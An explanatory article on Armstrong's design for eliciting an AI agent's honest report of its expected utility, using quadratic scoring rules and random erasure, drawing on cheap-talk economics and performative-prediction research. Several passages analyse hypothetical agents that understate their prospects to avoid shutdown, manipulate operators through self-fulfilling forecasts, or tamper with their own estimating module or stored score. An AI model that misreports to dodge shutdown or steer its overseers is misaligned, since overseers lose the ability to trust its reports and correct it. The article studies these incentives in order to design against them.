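# Getting an AI agent to report its own expected utility honestly

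## The question and the ideas it rests on

Honest reporting of expected utility is a narrow problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. It concerns an agent that chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of u, a numerical measure of success. Such an agent has an estimate of how well it will do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether anyone could build an agent that keeps maximizing u and also prints that estimate truthfully. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, replied with a design.

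An honest report of an agent's expected utility would be useful to its operators. Suppose they expect a task to go moderately well and the agent reports near-certain success. Either the agent knows something they don't, or it has found a way to score highly that they never intended. But once the operators act on the number, the agent has a reason to choose it for its effect on them, and this causes most of the difficulty.

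### Utility, expectation and scale

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Expected utility*, by Fabiano, RobertM and colleagues, defines the expected utility of an action as the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability.

An agent that runs a greenhouse for a season might have a utility u of 1 for a full crop, 0.5 for half a crop and 0 for no crop. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 under its best planting plan, so its expected utility is 0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.90. A second plan, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, has an expected utility of 0.70. The agent picks the first plan, and an honest report is 0.90. This is an average over what might happen, while one season can only yield 1, 0.5 or 0, so nobody can check the report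 by looking at one harvest.

The scale of such numbers is partly a matter of convention. If we replace u with 100u + 20, the two plans' expected utilities become 110 and 90 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, but the agent makes the same choice. The same is true of every other decision, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number never change which expected value is larger. A reader who doesn't know the scale therefore can't interpret a report of 110. Armstrong takes a utility function with an upper and a lower bound and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a report of 0.9 means that the agent rates its prospects exactly as highly as a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst.

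A boxed agent is one whose only effect on the world is the message it outputs. The greenhouse agent is not boxed, since it waters plants and opens vents; a boxed version could only answer questions about the greenhouse. An indicator, written I_E for an event E, equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. Its average is the probability of E, so if E happens one time in a thousand, I_E averages 0.001. If an agent's payoff is multiplied by I_E, it is zero whenever E does not happen, so the agent plans only for the cases where E happens.

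People disagree about whether advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. Some argue that they must act as if they were maximisers, because any other agent could be exploited. The peer-reviewed article *Will AI avoid exploitation?* sets out this argument and concludes that it fails, but that the way it fails is useful for understanding how to model such systems. Armstrong assumes the agent is a maximiser, so his reasoning applies to agents that actually have a utility function and maximise it.

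### Why simply asking fails

Suppose the operators ask the greenhouse agent for its expected utility and give it no aim besides u. Printing a number is then an action like opening a vent, and the agent ranks it by its effect on the crop. Because u does not include accuracy, the agent will print the true number only when that number happens to influence its readers in the way that is best for the crop.

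Suppose the agent's true expected utility is 0.9 if the operators leave it running, but they shut it down if it reports more than 0.7. They doubt that ordinary gardening can do that well, and reasonably suspect that an agent reporting such a high value has found a way to register a full crop without growing one. A shutdown would leave the plants untended and reduce the expected utility to, say, 0.2. The agent therefore gets 0.2 if it reports 0.9 but 0.9 if it reports 0.7 or less, so it understates its expected utility.

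The operators cannot correct the reports by learning how much to add back. Printing 0.7, 0.4 or 0 serves the agent equally well, since all three keep it running, and an agent whose true expectation was only 0.5 would choose from the same range. Operators will instead get inflated numbers if they shut down agents with poor prospects or give more resources to agents with good ones. Both distortions follow from u and from how people respond to what they read, even if the agent has no desire to deceive anyone.

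### Messages that cost nothing

Economists have studied this situation for decades as "cheap talk". A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then acts. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) defines cheap talk as communication in which the message affects payoffs only through what the receiver does next. Economists usually study the equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given the other's behaviour and the receiver draws correct inferences from the messages. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to what the sender knows and the receiver ignores it. In some games no equilibrium is more informative than this. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always prefers the same one.

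The shutdown case fits that description if the agent is better off running than shut down, whatever the state of the greenhouse. If one of two messages gives the agent a better chance of staying on, it always sends that one, whether its true expectation is 0.9 or 0.5. The only messages it will use are therefore those that give it the same chance of staying on, so the operators' decision does not depend on which one it sends. The agent can fool operators who follow a fixed rule about 0.7. Operators who understand its incentives avoid being fooled, but they still learn nothing they can act on.

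A little honesty is possible when the receiver has more than two actions to choose from. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) analysed senders who care only about what the receiver does, such as a salesperson who wants to sell whichever product pays the higher commission. In one of their examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which it is. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gains 2 if the second passes, 1 if the first passes and nothing if neither does. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure that it is the good one, and at exactly three-quarters he is indifferent between passing it and passing neither.

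Plain honesty fails here because the think tank would always name the second reform and the lawmaker would stop listening. The think tank can be credible if it makes its favourite message less informative. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is the good one, and also a third of the time when it isn't. On hearing this advice, the lawmaker is exactly three-quarters sure that the second reform is good, and he passes it half the time. That is worth 1 to the think tank on average, the same as recommending the first reform, so it has no reason to depart from this pattern. More generally, every message such a sender uses in equilibrium must be worth the same to it on average.

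This gives little support to the hope of getting an exact number from an agent. The sender's messages are coarse and deliberately noisy, and it sticks to this pattern only because it is indifferent. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, but he leaves the question open. If the sender had a slight extra preference about what the receiver does, it seems that this preference, rather than the facts, would determine which message it sends.

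The older and better-known model concerns senders whose aims do depend on the facts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Signalling is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer, and precision falls quickly as they diverge. Suppose the hidden fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, the sender wants the action to be higher by 0.1 (the bias), and each loses the square of the distance from what they want. In Wolitzky's solution, each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. At most two intervals then fit between 0 and 1, one from 0 to 0.3 and the other from 0.3 to 1, so the sender can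 credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

When the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, a fully honest equilibrium exists. An agent that completely shared its operators' aims would have no motive to distort its report. This result is of limited help, because operators who were sure their agent was like this would have much less use for its report.

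### Where the design came from

Armstrong's work on honest answers grew out of a solitary retreat, sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to come up with new ideas for controlling AI. He returned with sixteen. He collected these and many later ones in an index post, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), where he described a common thread: "if you want something, you have to define it, then code it". On this view, honesty has to be part of what the agent is built to maximise.

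In an early attempt, *Optimiser to Oracle*, posted on 22 September 2015, Armstrong aimed to get an honest yes or no answer to whether some event X changes the expected value of a utility function v by more than a given amount c. His later design for a boxed agent produced the expectation itself, as a single number. Armstrong also adapted that design to give probabilities of particular events and expectations conditional on them, and he presented it as superseding his previous posts on the subject.

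A comment on that post led to the version of the problem for an agent that acts. The commenter restated the proposal in machine learning terms, saying that if a learner's output influences what it predicts, you should hide the output whenever you gather training data. He then suggested the more interesting problem of training a learner to do some other task while also revealing useful information about its internal state. His example was an agent that picks its actions to maximise a utility function and honestly reports its expectation of that function. When Armstrong took up the problem, he credited the question to Christiano.

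In the discussion, Armstrong suggested two replies. The agent could pursue u and then have a different utility function swapped in when it had to report, or it could have from the start a modified utility function that refers to one particular future message. He developed the second idea into a full design in a follow-up post. He already expected that, as a side effect, the agent would want to learn more about its expected utility than it otherwise would. In a further post, he examined how peculiar the modified function is.

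The order of the two designs is more certain than their dates. Armstrong's index lists the boxed design, "True answers from AI", under 31 March 2016, but a summary of the series is dated 10 March. The index lists the design for the acting agent, "AI printing the utility value it's maximising", under 24 May 2017. Another entry appears twice, once in February 2016 and again on 24 May 2017, so the later date may well be that of a re-posting. The boxed design probably dates from early 2016, and the acting version from some time between then and May 2017.

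### A score and an erasure

In one variant that Wolitzky mentions, lying reduces the sender's payoff, and the reduction grows with the distance between the message and the truth. Operators cannot apply this directly to an AI agent, because someone would have to measure that distance, and only the agent knows its own expectation. Operators can eventually see the outcome, however.

The first part of Armstrong's design is therefore a score that compares the printed number with the actual value of u. The agent scores best on average by printing its true expectation. The second part is a random process that, on rare occasions, erases the message before anyone reads it. The score counts almost entirely on those occasions. In the greenhouse, the rule about 0.7 has no effect when nobody reads the message. The agent then gains nothing by printing 0.7, and printing anything other than 0.9 lowers its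 average score. The agent must choose its number before it knows whether the message will be erased, so the operators see the same number on all the other days.

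## A score that makes the true expectation the best number to state

To score the agent's number against the actual value of u, the operators need a formula that gives the agent its best average score when it prints its true expectation, Q. Suppose for now that the printed number doesn't affect the outcome, so Q is the same whatever the agent prints.

Some natural formulas fail even then. The operators might penalise the agent by the distance between its report q and the outcome u. The greenhouse agent, which gives a full crop a probability of 0.85, has a Q of 0.9. Its average distance is 0.17 if it prints 0.9 but only 0.10 if it prints 1, so it prints 1. The average distance is smallest at the median, the value with half the probability on either side, and here the median is a full crop. If the operators instead penalise the fourth power of the distance, which punishes large misses much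 more heavily, the agent's best report is about 0.72. If they penalise the square of the distance, its best report is exactly 0.9.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) showed that a score can be badly misleading when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. He simulated the daily price of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters: a statistician who stated the true mean each day, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. But the statistician had by far the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist.

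### The quadratic score

Armstrong's score for a report q and an outcome u is 2qu − q². When the agent writes q, the only quantity in the formula it doesn't know is u, whose average is Q, so its expected score is 2qQ − q².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is 2Q − 2q, which is zero only at q = Q. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so this point is a maximum, and the expected score there is Q². Rewriting the expected score as Q² − (q − Q)² gives the same result without calculus. The agent's report affects only the last term, which is the squared difference between the number it reports and its true expectation.

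For an agent with Q = 0.6, the expected scores are:

| Report q | Expected score | Loss compared with printing 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Statisticians call a score proper if an honest report maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The quadratic score is strictly proper for any distribution of u, because the derivation uses only the average of u.

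An agent that lies loses score on average, and the loss grows with the size of the lie, as in Wolitzky's variant of cheap talk. The operators never learn Q, but they can calculate the score using only the printed number and the outcome.

In the greenhouse, an agent that prints 0.9 scores 0.99 for a full crop, 0.09 for half a crop and −0.81 for none, so its expected score is 0.81. If it prints 1, it scores 1, 0 and −1, and its expected score is 0.80. Overstating raises its score by 0.01 for a full crop but lowers it by 0.09 for half a crop and by 0.19 for none, which reduces its expected score by 0.01.

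The negative scores are essential. If the operators thought −0.81 too harsh and counted every negative score as zero, the agent's best report would rise to about 0.95. Weather forecasters have had a similar problem with "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

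An economist who pays a human expert by such a formula must also consider the expert's attitude to risk, since someone who dislikes large losses may misreport to avoid them. Armstrong's agent doesn't have this problem because the score is a utility, not a sum of money, and the agent is assumed to maximise its expected value.

A practical weakness is that the expected score is nearly flat around its peak, so a report that is off by 0.01 lowers the expected score by only 0.0001. A perfect maximiser will still report the exact expectation, but a system that maximises only approximately might not.

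### The recipe behind it

The quadratic score belongs to a large family. Take any function f that is differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upward everywhere and has no straight stretches. Write f'(q) for its slope at q. The score

f(q) + f'(q)(u − q)

is then strictly proper, and its best expected value is f(Q). If f(q) = q², the slope is 2q and the score is q² + 2q(u − q), which simplifies to 2qu − q².

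A graph of y = x² from x = 0 to x = 1 shows why. When the agent prints q, it selects the line tangent to the curve at x = q. When the outcome arrives, the score is the height of that line at x = u. Because the line is straight, its average height over the possible outcomes equals its height at the average outcome, x = Q, so the agent should choose the tangent that is highest there. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, so no tangent is higher than f(Q) at x = Q, and only the tangent drawn at Q reaches that height. For Q = 0.6, the tangent for an honest report has a height of 0.36 at x = 0.6, while the tangent drawn at 0.8 has a height of 0.32 there. The difference of 0.04 is the loss shown in the table.

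Straight stretches in f would leave the agent free to misreport. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the zero-one score. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster gets 1 if the outcome she rated more likely happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.6 expects a score of 0.6 whether she states 0.6 or 0.95. Her honest report is optimal, but so is any other number above 0.5, because f is V-shaped here and all those reports share the same tangent line.

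Convexity is also necessary. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score of any fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. An honest forecaster must get the highest expected score available at every true probability, so her score follows the upper edge of these lines. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) points out that such an edge is always convex. Gneiting gives the corresponding result for averages of numerical quantities: under mild conditions, the penalties that make the mean the best report are exactly those of the form f(u) − f(q) − f'(q)(u − q), with f convex. This penalty is f(u) minus the score in the recipe, and since the report cannot change f(u), minimising the penalty means maximising the score.

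### Paying the weatherman

These results began with weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and he proposed the quadratic score for probabilities in 1950. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1956, John McCarthy stated the general condition for honesty and described the scores that satisfy it when there are finitely many outcomes.

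In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled his original problem. A client pays a weatherman based on the probabilities he states and the weather that follows, and the payment must lead him to state the probabilities he actually believes. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to carry out whatever experiments the client would have chosen to pay for. His solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. He admitted that Gleason had found an error affecting the case with only two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest and never understood exactly what was wrong.

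Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex functions to generalise McCarthy's result to forecasts stated as probability densities. Savage's work from the same year matters most for an agent reporting its expected utility. Earlier work had dealt with the probabilities of events, and Frongillo and Kash trace the study of how to elicit the expected value of a quantity to Savage. In a 2007 article that became the standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery proved a version of McCarthy's result for general sets of outcomes and made Savage's formula for probability forecasts rigorous.

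The recipe reached AI safety through work on oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) state it for any strictly convex differentiable function and apply it to questions such as what a company's share price will be in three months.

### Squared error and the logarithmic score

The negative squared error, −(q − u)², expands to 2qu − q² − u², which is the quadratic score minus u². Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle cannot influence the u² term, so its best answer is unchanged. If u is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the average of u² is 0.6, so every expected score in the table falls by 0.6. The honest report now gets −0.24 instead of 0.36, which is still the highest expected score.

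Armstrong remarked in a discussion of his boxed design that squared error works "by coincidence". Squared error includes u², but q doesn't multiply that term, so it has no effect on which report is best. The fourth power of the distance has terms in which q multiplies u² and u³, so the best report depends on their averages as well as on Q. This is why the greenhouse agent would print 0.72 under that penalty.

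The logarithmic score is u log q + (1 − u) log(1 − q). Its expected value is Q log q + (1 − Q) log(1 − q), and the derivative with respect to q is Q/q − (1 − Q)/(1 − q). For Q between 0 and 1, that derivative is zero only at q = Q, and the second derivative is negative, so the true expectation is again the best report. The recipe gives this score when f(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The logarithmic score penalises mistakes near 0 and 1 much more heavily than the quadratic score does. With natural logarithms, an agent that believes 0.5 and reports 0.509 loses about 0.00016 on average, twice its loss under the quadratic score. If it believes 0.99 and reports 0.999, an error of the same size, it loses about 0.014, more than 170 times the quadratic loss. An agent that reports exactly 1 when success is less than certain has an expected score of minus infinity. The logarithmic score may therefore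 suit imperfect agents whose prospects are very good or very bad, since the quadratic score gives them little reason to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. More broadly, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so someone has to decide which errors matter.

Armstrong acknowledged that the logarithmic formula would be the more usual choice, but he preferred the quadratic one because it was much easier to work with. For a boxed agent that cannot affect u, the quadratic, squared-error and logarithmic scores all produce the same report, but they create different incentives once an agent can act on u.

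### Facts in the world and internal probabilities

A designer might try to define honesty without a scoring rule, by giving the agent utility whenever the number it prints matches its internal estimate. In some earlier designs, Armstrong used the agent's own probability estimates to help define what it should maximise. He called the results pseudo-utilities and was never comfortable with them, because he thought they were likely to be unstable if the agent improved itself.

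Suppose the greenhouse agent gets utility for printing whatever number its estimating module produces. It can guarantee a match by rewriting the module to produce 0.5 every time and then printing 0.5. Even without such a trick, the definition can break if the agent redesigns itself and spreads the module's work across the whole system, because "the module's estimate" may then no longer refer to anything.

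The quadratic score uses only u, which depends on the crop, and q, the number the agent writes in its message. Both are facts about the world, and neither refers to the agent's beliefs. The agent writes Q because, given its beliefs, no other number has a higher expected score. The operators therefore learn an internal quantity without having to define it or find it inside the machine.

If the agent considers the same rewrite under this score, it evaluates the change using its current beliefs, under which Q is 0.9. A successor that always printed 0.5 would have an expected score of 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, while one that kept the estimate intact would have 0.81. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its ability to estimate u, and the score keeps its meaning however the agent rearranges its internal parts.

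Armstrong argued this informally and did not prove that such an agent would be stable. The argument also relies on the agent caring about the crop and the message themselves. An agent that cared only about a score stored in a computer's memory could raise the score by editing the memory.

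## What goes wrong when the scored report is read

Under the quadratic score, honest reporting is the agent's best policy only if Q stays the same whatever the agent prints. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that he required that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. The assumption fails once people read the report and act on it.

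Suppose the greenhouse agent still faces shutdown for any report above 0.7, but now cares only about the quadratic score. If it prints 0.9, its expected utility falls to 0.2 and its expected score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 = −0.45. If it prints 0.7, it stays on, its expected utility is 0.9, and its expected score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.49 = 0.77, the highest it can get. So it prints 0.7, which understates its expected utility by 0.2.

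### A worked calculation

Reactions can also be gradual. Suppose the agent is boxed, and the operators give the greenhouse more water and fertiliser when its number is higher. After a report of q, the expected utility is

Q(q) = 0.3 + 0.2q.

The agent's expected score is then 2q(0.3 + 0.2q) − q², or 0.6q − 0.6q², which is highest at q = 0.5. But when the agent prints 0.5, its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the report is 0.1 too high.

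A self-consistent prediction is one that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Here the only one is 0.375, the solution to q = 0.3 + 0.2q. The agent's expected score is Q(q)² − (q − Q(q))², where Q(q) = 0.3 + 0.2q. If the agent prints 0.375, it is exactly right, but its expected score is about 0.141, compared with 0.15 if it prints 0.5. Overstating loses it 0.01 through inaccuracy but gains it about 0.019, because the higher prediction improves the crop's results, on which the operators score the agent.

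A stronger reaction to the report can make it useless. If the expected utility is 0.3 + 0.35q, where q is the report, the agent reports 1, claiming certain success, when its true expectation is 0.65. If higher reports lower the expected utility, as in 0.3 − 0.2q, the agent understates it, reporting about 0.21 when the truth is about 0.26.

### Why honest reports are almost never optimal

Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert, human or AI, who states probabilities for a finite list of outcomes and wants the highest expected score. The expert knows what it would believe after each possible report, but the questioner does not. A report is "performatively optimal" if it has the highest expected score once its influence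 on those beliefs is taken into account. It is a "fixed point" if it equals the expert's beliefs after making it. In the worked calculation, 0.5 is performatively optimal and 0.375 is the fixed point. The paper uses fixed points as its standard of honesty because readers can rely on such reports when they decide what to do.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a single number. Under the general recipe, the expected score is f(q) + f'(q)(Q(q) − q), with f strictly convex. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the derivative is zero:

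f''(q)(Q(q) − q) + f'(q)Q'(q) = 0.

The first term is the gain from moving the report towards the truth, and the second is the gain from moving the outcome in whichever direction earns a higher score. At a self-consistent report the first term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the second is zero too. This requires either the reaction or f to have zero slope at that point.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the reaction to a report is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and self-consistent.

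They also show that every strictly proper score has this problem. The proof starts with a world in which any probability the expert reports becomes the true one. Every report q is then self-consistent and has an expected score of f(q). Because f is strictly convex, for any report between the extremes there is another that scores higher. Now add a slight pull towards the first report, so that it becomes the only self-consistent one. If the pull is weak enough, the other report still scores higher. The expert therefore prefers an inaccurate report even though the world dampens the report's influence and an accurate one is available.

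### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the report is a single number, its error is at most the slope of the reaction times |f'(q)|/f''(q). For Armstrong's score, this bound is the slope times q. In the worked calculation it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the actual error. If the slope is always below 1, the report's distance from the self-consistent report is at most the first bound divided by 1 minus the largest slope. In the worked calculation this is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which equals the actual distance.

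Once the report is read, scores that were interchangeable give different answers. The table applies three of them to the same reaction, 0.3 + 0.2q, where u is either 0 or 1. The last column gives the largest error the bound allows for any reaction with a slope of at most 0.2.

| Score | Best report | Expected utility that results | Error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2qu − q² | 0.500 | 0.400 | +0.100 | 0.200 |
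| Negative squared error | 0.333 | 0.367 | −0.033 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic | 0.337 | 0.367 | −0.030 | 0.045 |

For Armstrong's score, f(q) is q², which rises as q goes from 0 to 1, so the agent always gains from a higher expected utility. For the other two, f is lowest at one half, so the agent gains when the outcome becomes more certain in either direction. Here the expected utility is below one half, so the agent understates it to push the actual value lower. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a predictor with this incentive might push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not they are good for anyone. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the incentive to influence events exists even when the manipulation never reaches a fixed point.

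For a yes-or-no outcome, the first two scores differ only by u, which the agent could ignore when nobody read its report. Operators could use this difference by adding −0.75u to Armstrong's score, which moves the best report to exactly 0.375. But they would already have to know the self-consistent answer to choose the coefficient 0.75.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the symmetric form of the quadratic score, which is equivalent to negative squared error. With two outcomes and linear reactions, the worst errors matched their bound for slopes up to 0.5. They then generated 1,000 random linear reactions for predictions over five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.100, and the distance between the reported probabilities and the fixed point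 averaged 0.152. These simulations are too simple for the averages to serve as estimates for a real agent, but they suggest that the worked calculation is not an unusual case.

### Scores designed to shrink the error

Given this bound, one possible repair is to choose f so that |f'|/f'' is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this works for two outcomes. If the operators know a limit on how strongly reports can influence the outcome, they can choose a proper score that makes the error as small as they like. The same reasoning covers an agent that reports its expected utility as a single number, because the average of a score built by the recipe depends on the outcome only through Q.

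Exponential functions keep the error small. If f(q) = e^(20q), the ratio f'/f'' is 1/20 everywhere, so a slope of 0.2 produces an error of 0.01. In the worked calculation, the agent would report 0.3875 when the true value is 0.3775.

This score penalizes a given misreport about 22,000 times as heavily when the truth is 0.75 as when it is 0.25, so a trained system might learn to be accurate only near the top of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

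With three or more outcomes, the repair fails altogether. For any strength of influence, there is some error that no proper score can rule out, and when the influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to its strength. A report over three outcomes can move in two dimensions, so it can move along a contour on which honest predictions all earn the same score. The proof constructs a reaction in which a lie that moves the report along this contour shifts the true probabilities towards a higher score. Operators would face this problem if they asked the greenhouse agent for the separate probabilities of a full crop, half a crop and no crop.

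### Agents that take the outcome as given

So far, the agent has accounted for how its report affects its expected utility. Suppose instead that it treats its current expected utility as fixed and reports the number that scores best for that value. If it first reports 0.5, its expected utility becomes 0.4, so it reports 0.4 next. The reports that follow are 0.38, 0.376 and 0.3752, and they converge to 0.375.

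A report is "performatively stable" if such an agent would have no reason to change it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. Some training methods also lead to fixed points. When gradient descent adjusts a prediction to fit the observed outcomes without calculating how the prediction changed them, it converges to a fixed point under suitable conditions. In online learning, a predictor's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does, provided its rivals are judged on the outcomes that its own predictions produced. Prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

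The result depends on how the agent is trained. A method that tries out different reports and learns which ones score best will find the performative optimum instead. A search over training settings that keeps the version with the highest total score may also find it. The kind of agent Armstrong assumes, which plans ahead and maximises its expected score, would find it too.

### Why self-consistency is not enough

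Even an agent that gave only self-consistent reports might serve its operators badly. The first problem is that a self-consistent report may not exist. In the greenhouse with the 0.7 rule, any report up to 0.7 leads to an expected utility of 0.9 and any higher report leads to 0.2, so no report equals the expected utility it leads to. Social scientists argued about this problem long before AI. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces it to Morgenstern, who in 1928 thought accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. In 1954 Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent predictions can exist. When the prediction is a single number in a bounded range, one exists if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction. The 0.7 rule fails this condition because the outcome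 jumps from 0.9 to 0.2 once the report passes 0.7.

Perdomo shows that randomised predictions can be calibrated even when outcomes jump. The greenhouse agent could print 0.7 five times in seven and 0.701 the other two. The expected utility would then average 0.7, almost exactly what the agent printed, but the operators would shut down a healthy greenhouse two times in seven. Perdomo also constructs cases in which a perfectly calibrated predictor explains none of the variation in outcomes and has a squared error at least as large as that of every alternative considered.

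Operators could ask for two numbers instead, the expected utility if they leave the agent running and the expected utility if they shut it down. The correct answers, 0.9 and 0.2, don't depend on the report. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts like these restore a correct answer, but that ordinary proper scores still don't reliably elicit it. The agent can misstate one number to steer its readers towards the choice that earns the better score. Hudson gives an example of this and proposes making several predictors compete.

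The opposite difficulty is having too many self-consistent reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money partly because of its prediction. The readers' reaction in this example has three fixed points, at probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are honest reports, but a run is far more likely at 0.9 than at 0.1.

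If u is 1 for a run, Armstrong's score gives these reports expected values of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so an agent restricted to self-consistent reports picks 0.9 and helps to cause the run. If the operators had set u to 1 for the bank's survival, the same agent would have picked a 0.9 chance of survival. Without the restriction, the first agent reports 1, and the probability of a run becomes 0.946. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent choosing among fixed points by a strictly proper score never picks one that lies between the others. An agent that reports its own expected utility under Armstrong's score always favours the highest one. This can do harm, because u might not capture what the operators care about, which is partly why they wanted the report.

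In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong explores how far a self-consistent prediction can be from a sensible one. He imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1 million and asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, whatever it is, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Neither answer depends on the amount of the original cheque.

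Armstrong concedes that real donors aren't like this and that most predictions change behaviour only a little. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. The owner of a company making $100,000 a year might hear a forecast of zero profit, conclude that disaster is coming and close the business, making the forecast true. A forecast of $10 million might also come true, by leading the same owner to stake everything on one risky project that succeeds. A commenter objected that a simple predictor trained on past data would never find such forecasts, but Armstrong thought it might learn to manipulate people gradually, starting with ordinary forecasts that change behaviour slightly.

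A self-consistent answer can be the wrong goal for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope the prediction will help them prevent what it describes. If the greenhouse agent predicts a crop failure, the operators want to know so they can save the crop, which would make the report inaccurate.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, observed that people have little idea where a self-confirming prediction will fall unless they understand the structure of the world very well. A prediction of what would have happened if nobody had seen it is much easier to interpret. Armstrong and O'Rourke get an agent to make this kind of prediction by occasionally erasing its answer before anyone reads it.

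## Erasing the message and conditioning on the erasure

In Armstrong's boxed design, the operators ask for the expectation of u and the agent writes a message containing a single number q between 0 and 1. If it writes anything else, the message counts as 0.5. In a rare erasure event E, say one time in a hundred, a random process destroys the message before anyone can read it. Otherwise, the operators read the number and use it as they like.

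The agent's payoff is the quadratic score multiplied by the indicator of the erasure:

I_E × (2qu − q²).

The agent gets the full score if its message is erased and nothing if the message is read, regardless of what it wrote or how the operators respond.

### Why the agent reports the expectation given erasure

Write E(u|E) for the expectation of u given E, the average of u over the cases in which the erasure happens. The agent's expected payoff is then

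P(E) × (2q·E(u|E) − q²).

The factor P(E) shrinks the payoff of every report in the same proportion, so it does not affect which report is best. The remaining factor is the quadratic score with E(u|E) in place of Q. The best report is therefore q = E(u|E), and its expected payoff is P(E) × E(u|E)².

When people read a scored report, the expectation changes with the number reported. Here it can't, because when the message is erased, nobody learns q or acts on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that, for every possible report, the expectation given both the erasure and the report equals the expectation given the erasure alone.

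The boxed greenhouse agent's operators add more water and fertiliser when it reports a higher number q, so its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.2q. When it was scored on every message, it reported 0.5. Suppose instead that the process erases one message in a hundred and scores only the erased ones, and that operators who receive no number provide a basic ration, which gives an expected utility of 0.3. A report of 0.3 then has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, while a report of 0.5 has 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the agent reports 0.3. On the other ninety-nine days, the operators read 0.3 and add a little water, which raises the expected utility to 0.36, but the agent gains nothing from the improvement.

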